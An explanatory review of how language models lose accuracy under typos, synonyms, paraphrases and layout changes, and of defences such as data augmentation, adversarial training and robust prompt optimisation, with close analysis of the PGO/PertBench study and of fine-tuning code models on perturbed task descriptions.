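# Data augmentation as a defence against input perturbations in language models, and when too much diversity hurts

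## Input perturbations and the ways of training against them

An input perturbation is a change to a language model's input that should not change the correct answer, such as a misspelt word, a synonym, a reworded question or a different arrangement of line breaks. Such changes sometimes turn a model's right answer into a wrong one.

Data augmentation is a common defence. Developers make perturbed copies of their examples, keep the original answers, and add the copies to the data used to train or tune the system. They usually pick the perturbations at random. Targeted optimisation instead searches for the perturbations that hurt the current system most, or for the prompt or weights that best withstand them.

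### Perturbations at four levels

Suppose a model has to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The review below is positive, and it stays positive under every change in the table.

| Level | What changes | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nothing | Review: The acting was great and I loved the ending. Sentiment: |
| Character | Two letters swap places | Review: The acting was graet and I loved the ending. Sentiment: |
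| Word | A synonym replaces one word | Review: The acting was superb and I loved the ending. Sentiment: |
| Sentence | The whole review gets a new wording | Review: I loved how it ended, and the cast acted very well. Sentiment: |
| Layout | Capitals, separators and spacing | REVIEW- The acting was great and I loved the ending. (line break) SENTIMENT- |

Each level covers many operations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) built seven character-level operations, including inserting a letter, hitting a neighbouring key and switching to capitals, and seven word-level ones. For whole sentences, the software catalogue *perturber* (2026) includes paraphrase by another model, a change of register (formal, legal, childlike) and translation into a second language and back. Layout is part of the prompt template, the fixed wording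 and arrangement into which each task example is inserted. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) assembled templates from six components, such as the separator after a field name, with 4 to 16 options for each. With only four options per component, a multiple-choice task would have 4,096 possible layouts.

Changes to the input can easily break the condition that the correct answer stays the same. A dictionary might offer "large" as a synonym for "great", for example. Moradi and Samwald's synonym method turned "precious stone" into "valued rock", and they warn that someone should check word-level changes against the original label. They also tested negation, which deliberately reverses the meaning to see whether the model's answer changes too. This test is useful, but a negated review is not a perturbation in the sense used here.

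### Accidents and attacks

A typo such as "graet" in a review can be an accident or a deliberate attack. An attacker tries many edits and keeps one that gets the review misclassified. If a classifier errs on one in every thousand altered versions of the review, a single random typo causes an error 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who tries a thousand versions at random has about a 63% chance of finding a failure, and a guided search would do better. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's internals, from black-box attacks, which use only its inputs and outputs.

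Researchers do not always distinguish accidental perturbations from attacks. The benchmark *PromptRobust* (2023) uses attack algorithms to imitate typos, synonyms and differences of style. Its edits look like accidents, but the algorithms chose them by search, so the resulting losses are a better guide to how far performance can fall than to what an ordinary user will experience.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the altered input produces the wrong result. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) reports rates from 46% to 99.5% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, depending on the task, the type of edit and the part of the prompt attacked. These rates are for deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often GPT-4o fails on accidental typos.

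### Measuring the damage

For accidental noise, the basic quantities are clean performance (the score on unaltered test inputs) and perturbed performance (the score on altered ones). Relative degradation expresses the fall as a share of the starting point:

$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{perturbed}}{\text{clean}} \times 100\%.$$

Models can rank differently depending on whether their loss of accuracy is measured in percentage points or as a share of their original accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced neighbouring-key typos into one word out of ten. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning switched on, fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, and that of the much smaller Mistral-7B fell from 58.8% to 47.6%. GPT-5.4 lost more points (14.7 against 11.2) but a smaller share of its original accuracy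 (16% against 19%).

"Worst-case performance" can mean either accuracy under the single most damaging perturbation or the share of test items a model gets right under every perturbation. Suppose a model is perfect on clean inputs and each of four perturbations causes errors on a different tenth of the test set. Accuracy is 90% under any one perturbation, but the model gets only 60% of the items right under all four. An attacker who can choose the perturbation for each item can therefore reduce accuracy to 60%. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses this stricter item-by-item measure. Studies of prompt layout more often report the spread, which is the accuracy under the best template minus the accuracy under the worst.

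### How sensitive current models are

Misspellings still clearly hurt performance. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% in the keyboard test of Zhu and colleagues, so reasoning gave no protection and may have made the drop larger. The comparison used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, too few to tell how much larger. Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on four smaller open-weight models, which the team tested on 1,000 questions per benchmark.

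Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A familiar word is often one piece, while a misspelling breaks into rare fragments. Replacing the fragments with the original pieces fully restored accuracy. On school mathematics problems, swapping characters turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when the swap was in a number and 33% of the time otherwise. But swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, which changes the problem, so some of the measured loss on mathematics probably reflects changed problems rather than sensitivity to perturbations.

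*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: edits to characters and words, padding around the prompt (quotation marks, spaces, newlines), added context such as a persona, and paraphrase. The table gives the loss in accuracy points under the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the benchmarks, so it overstates the loss from a typical edit.

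| Model | Characters and words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Larger models do much better in the second column but hardly any better in the first. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may account for part of its losses. They also checked that their edits kept the questions answerable, and all the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the cases they judged. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and text from a model may be easier for other models to process, which could explain the low figures for paraphrase.

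Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to templates comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% under a conventional automatic score, which compares the probabilities of the answer options. When another model read the answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

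This is a strong objection to older results on layout, but it applies less obviously to typos, which don't change the requested answer format. Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. When people marked a sample of the same outputs, they reached the same verdict across all twelve templates on only 73% of the questions. On the rest, changing the template changed whether the answer was right, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

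Other recent evidence is similarly mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, found no statistically reliable shift in four models across 262 paraphrased questions, after two other models had screened out any paraphrase that might have altered the meaning. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests models as content moderators, replacing the two answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag" raised Gemma-2-9B's rate of missed violations on one benchmark from 6% to 46%, while rewording the policy did not change that rate. *LANTERN* (2026) reports an average loss of only 2.85% on an instruction-following test, with smaller losses for instruction-tuned models than for others.

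Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the newest models, and their successors may do better. Misspellings lowered the scores of even the strongest models tested by several points. Rewording lowered scores by anywhere from nothing to several points, and the drop from a new layout depended heavily on the model and on how the experimenter scored the answers.

### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

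A developer who wants to reduce these losses can change the model or change what it reads. Fine-tuning does the former. It continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) step by step so that the error on those examples falls. Many of the experiments use a cheap variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, set it out, LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it:

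$$W = W_0 + BA^\top,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with only $r$ columns each. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers in place of about 16.8 million.

Augmentation combines easily with fine-tuning, but better accuracy does not guarantee more stability. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune eight models on examples in many layouts. The fine-tuned models were much more accurate than the same models given only two solved examples in the prompt. However, the spread in accuracy between layouts shrank reliably in only one model, showed no clear difference in six, and grew in one.

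Prompt optimisation searches for a better instruction without changing the model's weights. A typical procedure proposes several wordings ("Is this review positive or negative?", "Name the sentiment of the review"), scores each on a sample of labelled examples, edits the best ones and repeats. It needs no access to the model's internals. According to *Beyond Magic Words* (2026), most such methods score only the exact wording under test, so a small paraphrase of the winning prompt can undo the gain. The paper proposes judging a prompt together with its close paraphrases. This need not reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found that, across 132,000 prompt variants, higher average performance went with lower variance.

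### Four objectives

The developer has to decide what to minimise, whether they are changing the weights or the prompt. Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from $y$. In prompt optimisation, the wording of the prompt takes the place of $\theta$.

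Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they stand:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Augmentation adds a second average. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of allowed perturbations and $r$ the distribution from which the developer draws a perturbation $a$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(a(x)), y)\big].$$

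In practice the developer draws one or a few perturbations per example, and usually keeps the clean example in the data as well. Adversarial training puts a maximum where augmentation has the inner average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ell(f_\theta(a(x)), y)\Big].$$

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) writes out these three side by side for perturbations that add a small quantity to the input. Text needs the more general $a(x)$, since one cannot add 0.01 to a word.

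Consistency training keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty when the outputs for the clean input and its perturbed copy differ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(a(x))\big)\big].$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two outputs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues name two common choices for $D$, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are standard ways of comparing probability distributions. The penalty cannot be used alone, because a model that called every review negative would be perfectly consistent.

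The film review shows how much the first three objectives can differ. The losses below are invented, as are the two models. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to "positive", so with two possible answers, any loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer.

| Version of the review | Share of random draws | Invented loss, model A | Invented loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0.10 | 0.40 |
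| Typo | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 30% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 25% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| New layout | 5% | 2.30 | 0.40 |

For model A the ordinary loss is 0.10. The augmentation loss is

$$0.40(0.20) + 0.30(0.10) + 0.25(0.20) + 0.05(2.30) = 0.275,$$

and the adversarial loss is 2.30. For model B all three are 0.40. Under the first two objectives A is the better model; under the third, B is. Yet A gives the wrong answer whenever the new layout appears, with 90% confidence, and B is never wrong. The low average hides the failure because the layout makes up only a twentieth of the draws. Had the developer drawn all four perturbations equally often, A's average would have been 0.70 and B would have come out ahead. The choice of $r$ is therefore part of the objective.

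Robey and colleagues stress that adversarial training tends to lower clean performance and to overcompensate for rare events. As a compromise, they require a low loss on most perturbations and ignore a chosen fraction of the worst ones. If the developer ignores the worst 10% of draws, model A's score is 0.20, and A is again the better model. Ignoring the worst draws is sensible if new layouts are rare accidents, but it is a mistake if somebody can choose the layout.

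The maximum is also hard to compute for text. If each of the nine words in the review had five substitutes, there would be about ten million versions to try. Adversarial training therefore searches only some of them or, as Li and colleagues note, perturbs the vectors that represent the words inside the model. Either way, it trains on the worst case it found, which may not be the worst possible one.

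Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on images, where a search can cover every perturbation in the set. They trained networks to read handwritten digits at five angles from 0 to 60 degrees. With ordinary training, a network read 99.2% of upright digits correctly, but only 28.9% of digits correctly at every angle. Augmentation with the most extreme rotation raised the second figure to 93.6%. Adversarial training raised it to 94.0% but cut accuracy on upright digits to 94.7%. Adversarial training with a consistency penalty scored about 99% on both measures, so adversarial training does not have to reduce accuracy on upright digits. But a sentence has far more possible wordings than the five rotations tested here.

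### Four quantities behind "more augmentation"

A developer can increase augmentation in four ways. They can use more kinds of perturbation (perturbation diversity), make more copies of each example, perturb a larger percentage of the training examples (the perturbed share), or make each copy differ more from its original (strength). Studies often change several of these at once.

If a developer adds one misspelt copy of each of 1,000 reviews, the training set has 2,000 examples, half of them perturbed, with one kind of perturbation. Adding a typo, a synonym, a paraphrase and a new layout for every review instead gives four kinds of perturbation, but it also increases the set to 5,000 examples and the perturbed share to 80%. In general, adding $k$ perturbed copies of every example to the originals gives a perturbed share of $k/(k+1)$. If performance then falls, the cause could be the variety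 or the smaller proportion of clean text. To increase diversity without changing the perturbed share or the size of the training set, the developer could make one copy of each review and divide the copies equally among the four kinds, though this reduces the number of misspelt copies from 1,000 to 250. Some experiments on prompts have found that too much diversity does harm, but such a result is hard to interpret unless the other quantities stayed fixed.

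The number of kinds of perturbation in a study depends partly on how they are counted. *perturber* lists typos that follow a fixed rule and typos that a model invents as two perturbations, where another study might count one. Such distinctions can matter. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, swapped letters reduced the accuracy of all four open-weight models on school mathematics more than neighbouring-key errors did, although both are kinds of typo.

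The natural measure of strength for typos is the fraction of words affected. As Zhu and colleagues raised this fraction from 5% to 30%, the average accuracy of the open-weight models fell steadily to below 40%, compared with 74% on clean prompts. Paraphrases have no such obvious measure, so it is hard to compare their strength with that of typos. Either kind of change is too strong to count as a perturbation if, for example, a careful reader could no longer tell that a positive review was positive. The label on the altered copy is then an error in the training data.

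## Searching for a prompt that withstands nine kinds of perturbation

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-aware Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used augmentation to improve prompts, but on some tasks the resulting prompt did worse than an untuned one. They blamed "the excessive diversity of perturbations" in the data. Their own method, a kind of targeted optimisation called BATprompt, beat augmentation on every task. In a later version of the paper, *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, they call the method PGO and the test data PertBench.

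Augmentation clearly did badly on one of the three tasks. It is much less certain that diversity was the cause, because the experiment does not separate diversity from the other differences between the methods.

### The PertBench test set

Six of PertBench's eight data sets test classification. SST-2, CR, MR and SST-5 involve classifying reviews by sentiment, AG's News involves classifying news items by topic, and TREC involves classifying questions by type (such as whether they are about a person, a place or a number). The other two are XSum, which tests summarising news articles, and ASSET, which tests simplifying sentences. Each data set has 200 test examples.

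Shi and colleagues took nine kinds of perturbation from earlier work and divided them into two classes. The noise class (P1 in the paper) adds typos and meaningless strings. The rewording class (P2) changes the words or the grammar but is meant to keep the meaning. For each task, they kept only the kinds that lowered the scores of existing hand-written prompts.

| Perturbation | Class | Classification | Summarisation | Simplification |
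|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in words | Noise | Kept | Kept | – |
| Changed letters | Noise | Kept | Kept | – |
| Extra characters | Noise | – | – | – |
| Meaningless handle added | Noise | – | Kept | Kept |
| Synonyms | Rewording | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Unimportant words deleted | Rewording | Kept | – | Kept |
| Neutral words added | Rewording | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Paraphrase | Rewording | Kept | Kept | Kept |
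| Changed sentence structure | Rewording | Kept | Kept | Kept |

So no task uses all nine kinds of perturbation. The selection also puts the main baseline, a hand-written "manual prompt", at a disadvantage, because the test contains only perturbations that had already hurt hand-written prompts. A tuned prompt that still loses to the manual one has therefore done very badly.

The perturbed texts are more like deliberate attacks than accidental errors, because the language model that wrote them was instructed to apply a given kind of change, keep the meaning and make a model perform badly. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave averages of 80% to 86% on the classification sets. The average was lowest on SST-5, whose five labels are terrible, bad, okay, good and great. A synonym can easily move a review from "good" to "great", so some SST-5 labels are probably wrong after perturbation.

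### How PGO writes a prompt

PGO uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both to attack the prompt and to repair it. It starts from a hand-written prompt and clean examples, then repeats five steps.

1. It draws a few clean examples at random: five when tuning against noise, three when tuning against rewording.
2. GPT-3.5 perturbs each example so as to lower the score. Noise perturbations go on top of one another, so that "I like apple" becomes "I lide apple" and then "I lide apple.@jjs". Rewordings would interfere with each other, so GPT-3.5 applies each one separately to the original and PGO pools the results. PGO keeps the most damaging texts that stay close enough to the original, measured by character edits for noise and by similarity of meaning for rewording.
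3. GPT-3.5 compares the perturbed texts with their originals and summarises the differences in words.
4. GPT-3.5 reads the current prompt together with this summary, writes an improved prompt, and paraphrases it to provide more candidates.
5. PGO scores the candidates on perturbed examples and carries the best one into the next round.

Shi and colleagues call the summary in step 3 a "gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient is the set of derivatives that gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. PGO instead uses text to guide changes to the prompt, without calculating derivatives. The search stops after five rounds because a sixth made the summarisation prompt markedly worse.

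In step 5 the loss is a sum over kinds of perturbation. If $x'_i$ is the version of input $x$ perturbed in the $i$-th way, and $p$ is the prompt, PGO looks for

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(p, x'_i), y\big)\right].$$

PGO therefore looks for the worst text within each kind of perturbation, but weights all kinds equally when it chooses a prompt. A true worst-case search would take the maximum over the kinds instead.

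The search used about 26,000 tokens for noise on SST-5 and just over a million for rewording on XSum. EvoPrompt, an established method that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, needed at least 4.2 million on SST-5.

### The augmentation baseline

The augmentation baseline also produces a prompt. GPT-3.5 receives the perturbed training texts and improves the instruction over several rounds, and no model weights change. This limits what we can conclude about augmentation in general, because fine-tuning on misspelt reviews can change how a model processes misspellings, whereas a prompt can only contain instructions for handling them.

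The table gives average scores with GPT-3.5 as the tested model, recalculated from the individual results. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between a summary and a reference summary. SARI compares a simplified sentence with the original and several reference versions to measure how well words were added, deleted and kept. Classification scores are percentages of correct answers. PGO* is PGO without its attack phase.

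| Method | Summaries, noise (ROUGE-1) | Summaries, rewording (ROUGE-1) | Simplification, noise (SARI) | Simplification, rewording (SARI) | Classification, noise | Classification, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt | 14.98 | 15.00 | 36.67 | 36.51 | 74.4 | 71.4 |
| Augmentation | 11.39 | 12.19 | 44.87 | 44.28 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| EvoPrompt | 17.52 | 17.19 | 44.61 | 46.56 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
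| PGO* | 18.20 | 18.22 | 45.28 | 45.73 | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| PGO | 21.35 | 21.14 | 45.79 | 47.85 | 75.5 | 73.2 |

Averaged over both classes, the classification scores are 72.2 for augmentation, 72.9 for the manual prompt and 74.3 for PGO. The later version of the paper gives 73.2 for PGO, which is about a point too low.

EvoPrompt's classification scores are poor evidence of how well it handles perturbations. It got 1.5% on TREC, where guessing among the six labels would give about 17%. With GPT-4o-mini it got only 2% on clean TREC questions, so its prompt failed even without perturbations, probably because it led the model to answer in words other than the expected labels.

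### Was diversity the cause?

Shi and colleagues argue that a wide mix of perturbations keeps GPT-3.5 from focusing on any of them, which makes the prompt it writes worse. This is possible, since a model given misspelt, paraphrased and padded texts together might write a less precise instruction than it would from a narrower set.

If too much diversity were the cause, the harm should appear on all three tasks, but it doesn't. Augmentation scored about 3 points below the manual prompt on summaries but about 8 points above it on simplification. The two tasks had nearly the same number of kinds of perturbation (seven for summaries, six for simplification), so it is hard to see how diversity alone could worsen one prompt and improve the other.

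Augmentation and the manual prompt performed more similarly on classification. Under noise, augmentation did better than the manual prompt on SST-2, the same on MR and worse on the other four data sets. Most of the average gap comes from TREC, where augmentation was 6.5 points behind. Under rewording, augmentation was 4.1 points ahead on TREC and slightly ahead on average. With 200 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so differences of this size on a single data set could be partly due to chance.

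PGO is another difficulty for the paper's explanation, because it also works with several kinds of perturbation at once and adds them all up in its loss. However, PGO tunes one prompt for noise and another for rewording, so each prompt covers a narrower range of perturbations than the augmentation baseline, which seems to have pooled all the perturbed data. That would fit the explanation if it were the only difference between the methods.

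PGO chooses perturbations intended to hurt performance, and it gives GPT-3.5 a description of what changed between each original and its perturbed copy. The augmentation baseline seems to have used perturbed texts without their originals, which would make its perturbed share 100%. An appendix to the later version says that the augmentation prompts stayed close to the manual prompt because GPT-3.5 had no guidance. If that is right, GPT-3.5 lacked information about what to fix, and using fewer kinds of perturbation might not have helped. But this can't fully explain the results, because the augmentation prompts still did much better than the manual prompt on simplification and much worse on summaries.

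In the ablation, removing the attack phase lowered PGO's scores by about 3 points on summaries, 3 to 4 on classification, and less on simplification, so the attacks, or the descriptions based on them, do contribute. PGO* can also be roughly compared with augmentation if, as the description suggests, it tunes on clean text. It scored 6 to 7 points higher than augmentation on summaries and about 1 point higher on simplification, but 1 to 2 points lower on classification. On this reading, perturbed data harmed the search for a summarisation prompt and slightly helped the search for a classification prompt. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of how many kinds of perturbation the data contained.

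### Better prompts or more robust ones?

Some of the gaps may also be due to the winning prompts describing their tasks better. The manual prompt for summaries was "How would you rephrase that in a few words?" PGO's best prompt against noise, "Identify the main idea or central theme of the text," doesn't mention noise. For simplification, PGO replaced "Simplify the text" with a request for easier words and no additional details. These prompts would probably help on clean text too, and Shi and colleagues did find PGO well ahead on clean summaries.

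Some of the classification prompts address perturbations. One for SST-2 contains an instruction to identify the sentiment "even if there are mistakes in spelling and typos". Others contain irrelevant material left over from the search. A prompt for AG's News includes an instruction to put nonsensical articles in an "Other" category, which the task doesn't have. Another mentions an American football coach and Major League Soccer, apparently because those names had appeared in the articles GPT-3.5 was comparing.

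A robust prompt should reduce how much performance drops when inputs are perturbed. Shi and colleagues report clean and perturbed scores for GPT-4o-mini on three data sets, using prompts they had tuned on GPT-3.5.

| Data set | Manual, clean | Manual, perturbed | PGO, clean | PGO, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 86.3 | 83.0 | 86.8 | 83.5 |
| SST-5 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| TREC | 63.3 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 61.1 |

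PGO's prompts score higher in every comparison, but perturbation lowers their scores just as much. On CR both prompts lose 3.3 points, and on TREC they lose 4.1 and 4.2. On SST-5 only PGO's prompt loses points. On these three datasets, PGO found somewhat better prompts but did not make the model less sensitive to perturbations. This may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but it means a high score on perturbed inputs is weak evidence of robustness.

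On the simplification task, typos in the input raised the SARI score on ASSET from 38.1 to 47.6, and Shi and colleagues dropped typos from that task because they did no harm. Part of the rise may come from how SARI is calculated. It gives credit for words that appear in the output and the references but not in the input, and a corrected typo would count as such a word. Shi and colleagues propose instead that perturbations introduce diversity, which encourages the model to reason. Elsewhere in the paper they say that diversity makes results worse, but they do not measure diversity in either case.

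### A controlled test

To find out whether diversity hurts, an experimenter would have to vary it alone, as some fine-tuning experiments have done with prompt templates. For example, every run of the search could use 280 perturbed examples and 280 clean ones, with the same optimiser, number of rounds and perturbation strength. In one run, all the perturbed examples would have typos. In the others, they would be split equally among two, four or seven kinds of perturbation, with 140, 70 or 40 examples of each.

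The single-kind run needs repeating for each of the seven kinds, since a set of typos may be easier to handle than a set of paraphrases. Each search also needs repeating from several random starts, because GPT-3.5 wrote its candidates with a setting that makes its output vary, and a poor prompt found by chance could be mistaken for an effect of diversity. Shi and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated searches.

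If performance fell as the number of kinds of perturbation rose, the cause could still be that there were fewer examples of each kind. A second series could keep 40 examples per kind and let the total grow, with clean examples added in proportion. If performance fell in both series, that would be good evidence that variety itself does harm.

The experimenter should test every prompt on clean text, on the kinds of perturbation used to tune it, and on kinds left out of tuning. Diversity may well reduce performance on typos but improve it on an unfamiliar perturbation by enough to make up for the loss. Running each series twice, once with random perturbations and once with attacks, and giving the optimiser the original texts both times would also help. A difference between PGO and augmentation would then come from how they choose perturbations.

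### Later searches for robust prompts

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but newer models still need some defence. Zhu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos reduced GPT-4o's average accuracy from 87.8% to 79.8%, almost as large a fall as GPT-5.4 showed without reasoning. Shi and colleagues also tested their prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2 7B, and PGO still outscored the manual prompt on both. Its advantage on simplification shrank from about 11 SARI points with GPT-3.5 to about 4 with GPT-4o-mini, mostly because the manual prompt did better with the newer model. The 2024 version of their paper gives no augmentation scores for either model.

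Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, replaced the average in prompt search with a worst case over mixtures. An open-weight model, Vicuna, proposes instructions, ChatGPT carries them out, and a statistical model of the scores so far guides the next proposal. The aim is

$$\max_v \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\text{score}(v; x, y)\big],$$

where $v$ is the instruction and $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the distributions of examples within a set distance of the usual one. This is milder than adversarial training, because the adversary can change how often each case occurs but can't pick the worst case every time. In the film-review example, model A had an average loss of 0.275 and model B one of 0.40. If an adversary may move a tenth of all draws from synonyms to the new layout, A's average rises by $0.10 \times (2.30 - 0.10) = 0.22$ to 0.495, and B becomes the better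 choice.

Li's adversary reweights tasks two at a time rather than perturbing inputs. Average accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 tasks improving, 8 unchanged and 6 getting worse. For rewriting text in a formal style, the abstract reports a rise from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but the results section reports a rise from 63% to 68%. The smaller gain is safer to use because it is reported with the task-by-task results. Neither gain measures how well the prompts work on inputs with typos.

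*Beyond Magic Words* addresses a different weakness, a prompt's sensitivity to its own wording. Its method, TARE, uses a model to generate several paraphrases of the current prompt, scores them on a batch of examples and picks the lowest-scoring one. An optimiser then proposes new prompts based on the current prompt and that paraphrase, and TARE keeps the candidate whose own worst paraphrase scores highest. A variant learns which parts of the prompt are fragile. In a counting task, for example, it might freely change "helpful counting assistant" to "cheerful counter" but make smaller changes to the instruction to give only the final number. Unlike PGO, TARE has a real maximum in the step that selects the prompt. However, it protects against a developer rewording the instruction, and the prompt it selects could still fail on a misspelt review.

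*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) selects prompts without searching over perturbations. For each question, it picks the candidate prompt for which a theorem allows the largest change to the input. The test measured only whether the final answers were correct and didn't include the paper's own measure of how much outputs fluctuate, so it can't show that the selected prompts were more stable.

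### Correcting the input first

A developer can also leave the task prompt alone and correct the user's text. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) made perturbed copies of questions and showed a model pairs of perturbed and clean versions, from which it wrote an instruction for correcting errors. They then used the corrected questions to search for an instruction for solving them. The perturbed copies teach the model to correct errors, and each comes with its clean version, which the augmentation baseline of Shi and colleagues apparently did not provide.

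On six sets of arithmetic problems, a standard prompt averaged 84.3% accuracy on clean questions and 77.5% on questions with character errors. The two-stage method, which combines correction and guidance, raised accuracy with character errors to 82.2%. Its gain was largest when the perturbation added irrelevant information, from 58.9% to 74.0%, and smallest when words were out of order, from 78.4% to 80.2%. Just asking for step-by-step reasoning recovered much of the loss in most cases. The two-stage method beat this simpler prompt by less than 3 points on four of the five kinds of perturbation, and by 15.6 points on irrelevant information.

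*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared input repair with prompt search on small models meant to run on phones and similar devices. For prompt search, it used EvoPrompt and two other optimisers, OPRO and PromptWizard, none of which is designed for robustness. The same small model had to write the prompts and solve the tasks. The repair system, also called POaaS, corrects errors, rewrites unclear sentences or adds a few facts, and leaves a prompt alone if it already looks good. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over three reasoning benchmarks.

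| Method | Clean | 15% of words deleted | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 63.7 | 40.2 | 37% |
| EvoPrompt | 59.8 | 32.4 | 46% |
| OPRO | 57.5 | 29.2 | 49% |
| PromptWizard | 48.8 | 20.4 | 58% |
| POaaS | 66.0 | 47.6 | 28% |

All three optimisers lowered performance on clean inputs and made it drop more under perturbation. Their prompts added between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens, which is a lot for a 3-billion-parameter model to process before the question. A stronger model might have written better prompts, so the comparison is stronger evidence against prompt search on small devices than against prompt search in general.

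Most of POaaS's protection came from its error corrector. With 10% of words deleted, the full system gained 7.0 points over no optimisation, the corrector alone gained 5.8, and the system without the corrector gained 0.6. Deleting words at random is harsher than ordinary typing errors, and it can remove a number or a "not" that no corrector could restore. Some of the remaining loss therefore comes from questions whose correct answer had changed or could no longer be worked out.

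## Fine-tuning code models on perturbed task descriptions

Fine-tuning on perturbed examples is an alternative to prompt search and input correction. Programming tasks are good for measuring its effect because running the code shows whether an answer is right. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small code models on 33 training sets each, producing 198 models. On average, models fine-tuned on perturbed data lost a smaller share of their accuracy under perturbation than the untuned models did, but fine-tuning on clean data achieved nearly as much.

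### Nine ways to perturb a programming task

Liu and colleagues tested the models on two standard collections of Python problems, HumanEval (161 tasks in their version) and MBPP (427 tasks), and their main results are for HumanEval. Each HumanEval prompt contains the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, usually with a few examples. The model writes the rest of the function, which counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

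The score, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for that task is $c/n$, and the score is the average over all tasks.

The nine kinds of perturbation come from *ReCode*, a benchmark by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022). One of its MBPP tasks is to write a function that finds all words of at least four characters in a string. The table shows how each kind of perturbation changes part of this task's description.

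| Level | Perturbation | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing errors | "which are ar leasy 4 characters long" |
| Character | Swapped letters | "at elast 4 chraacters long" |
| Character | Changed capitals | "at leAst 4 ChaRacterS LonG" |
| Word | Synonym added | "find discover all words" |
| Word | Synonym substituted | "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain" |
| Word | Changed word endings | "all word which was at least 4 character long" |
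| Sentence | Translation into German and back | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" |
| Sentence | Past tense | "which was at least 4 characters long" |
| Sentence | Future tense | "which will be at least 4 characters long" |

Five people compared 150 altered prompts with their originals, and in 90% of cases a majority judged the meaning exactly the same. However, some changes lose the technical meaning, such as replacing "string", the term for a piece of text in a program, with "chain".

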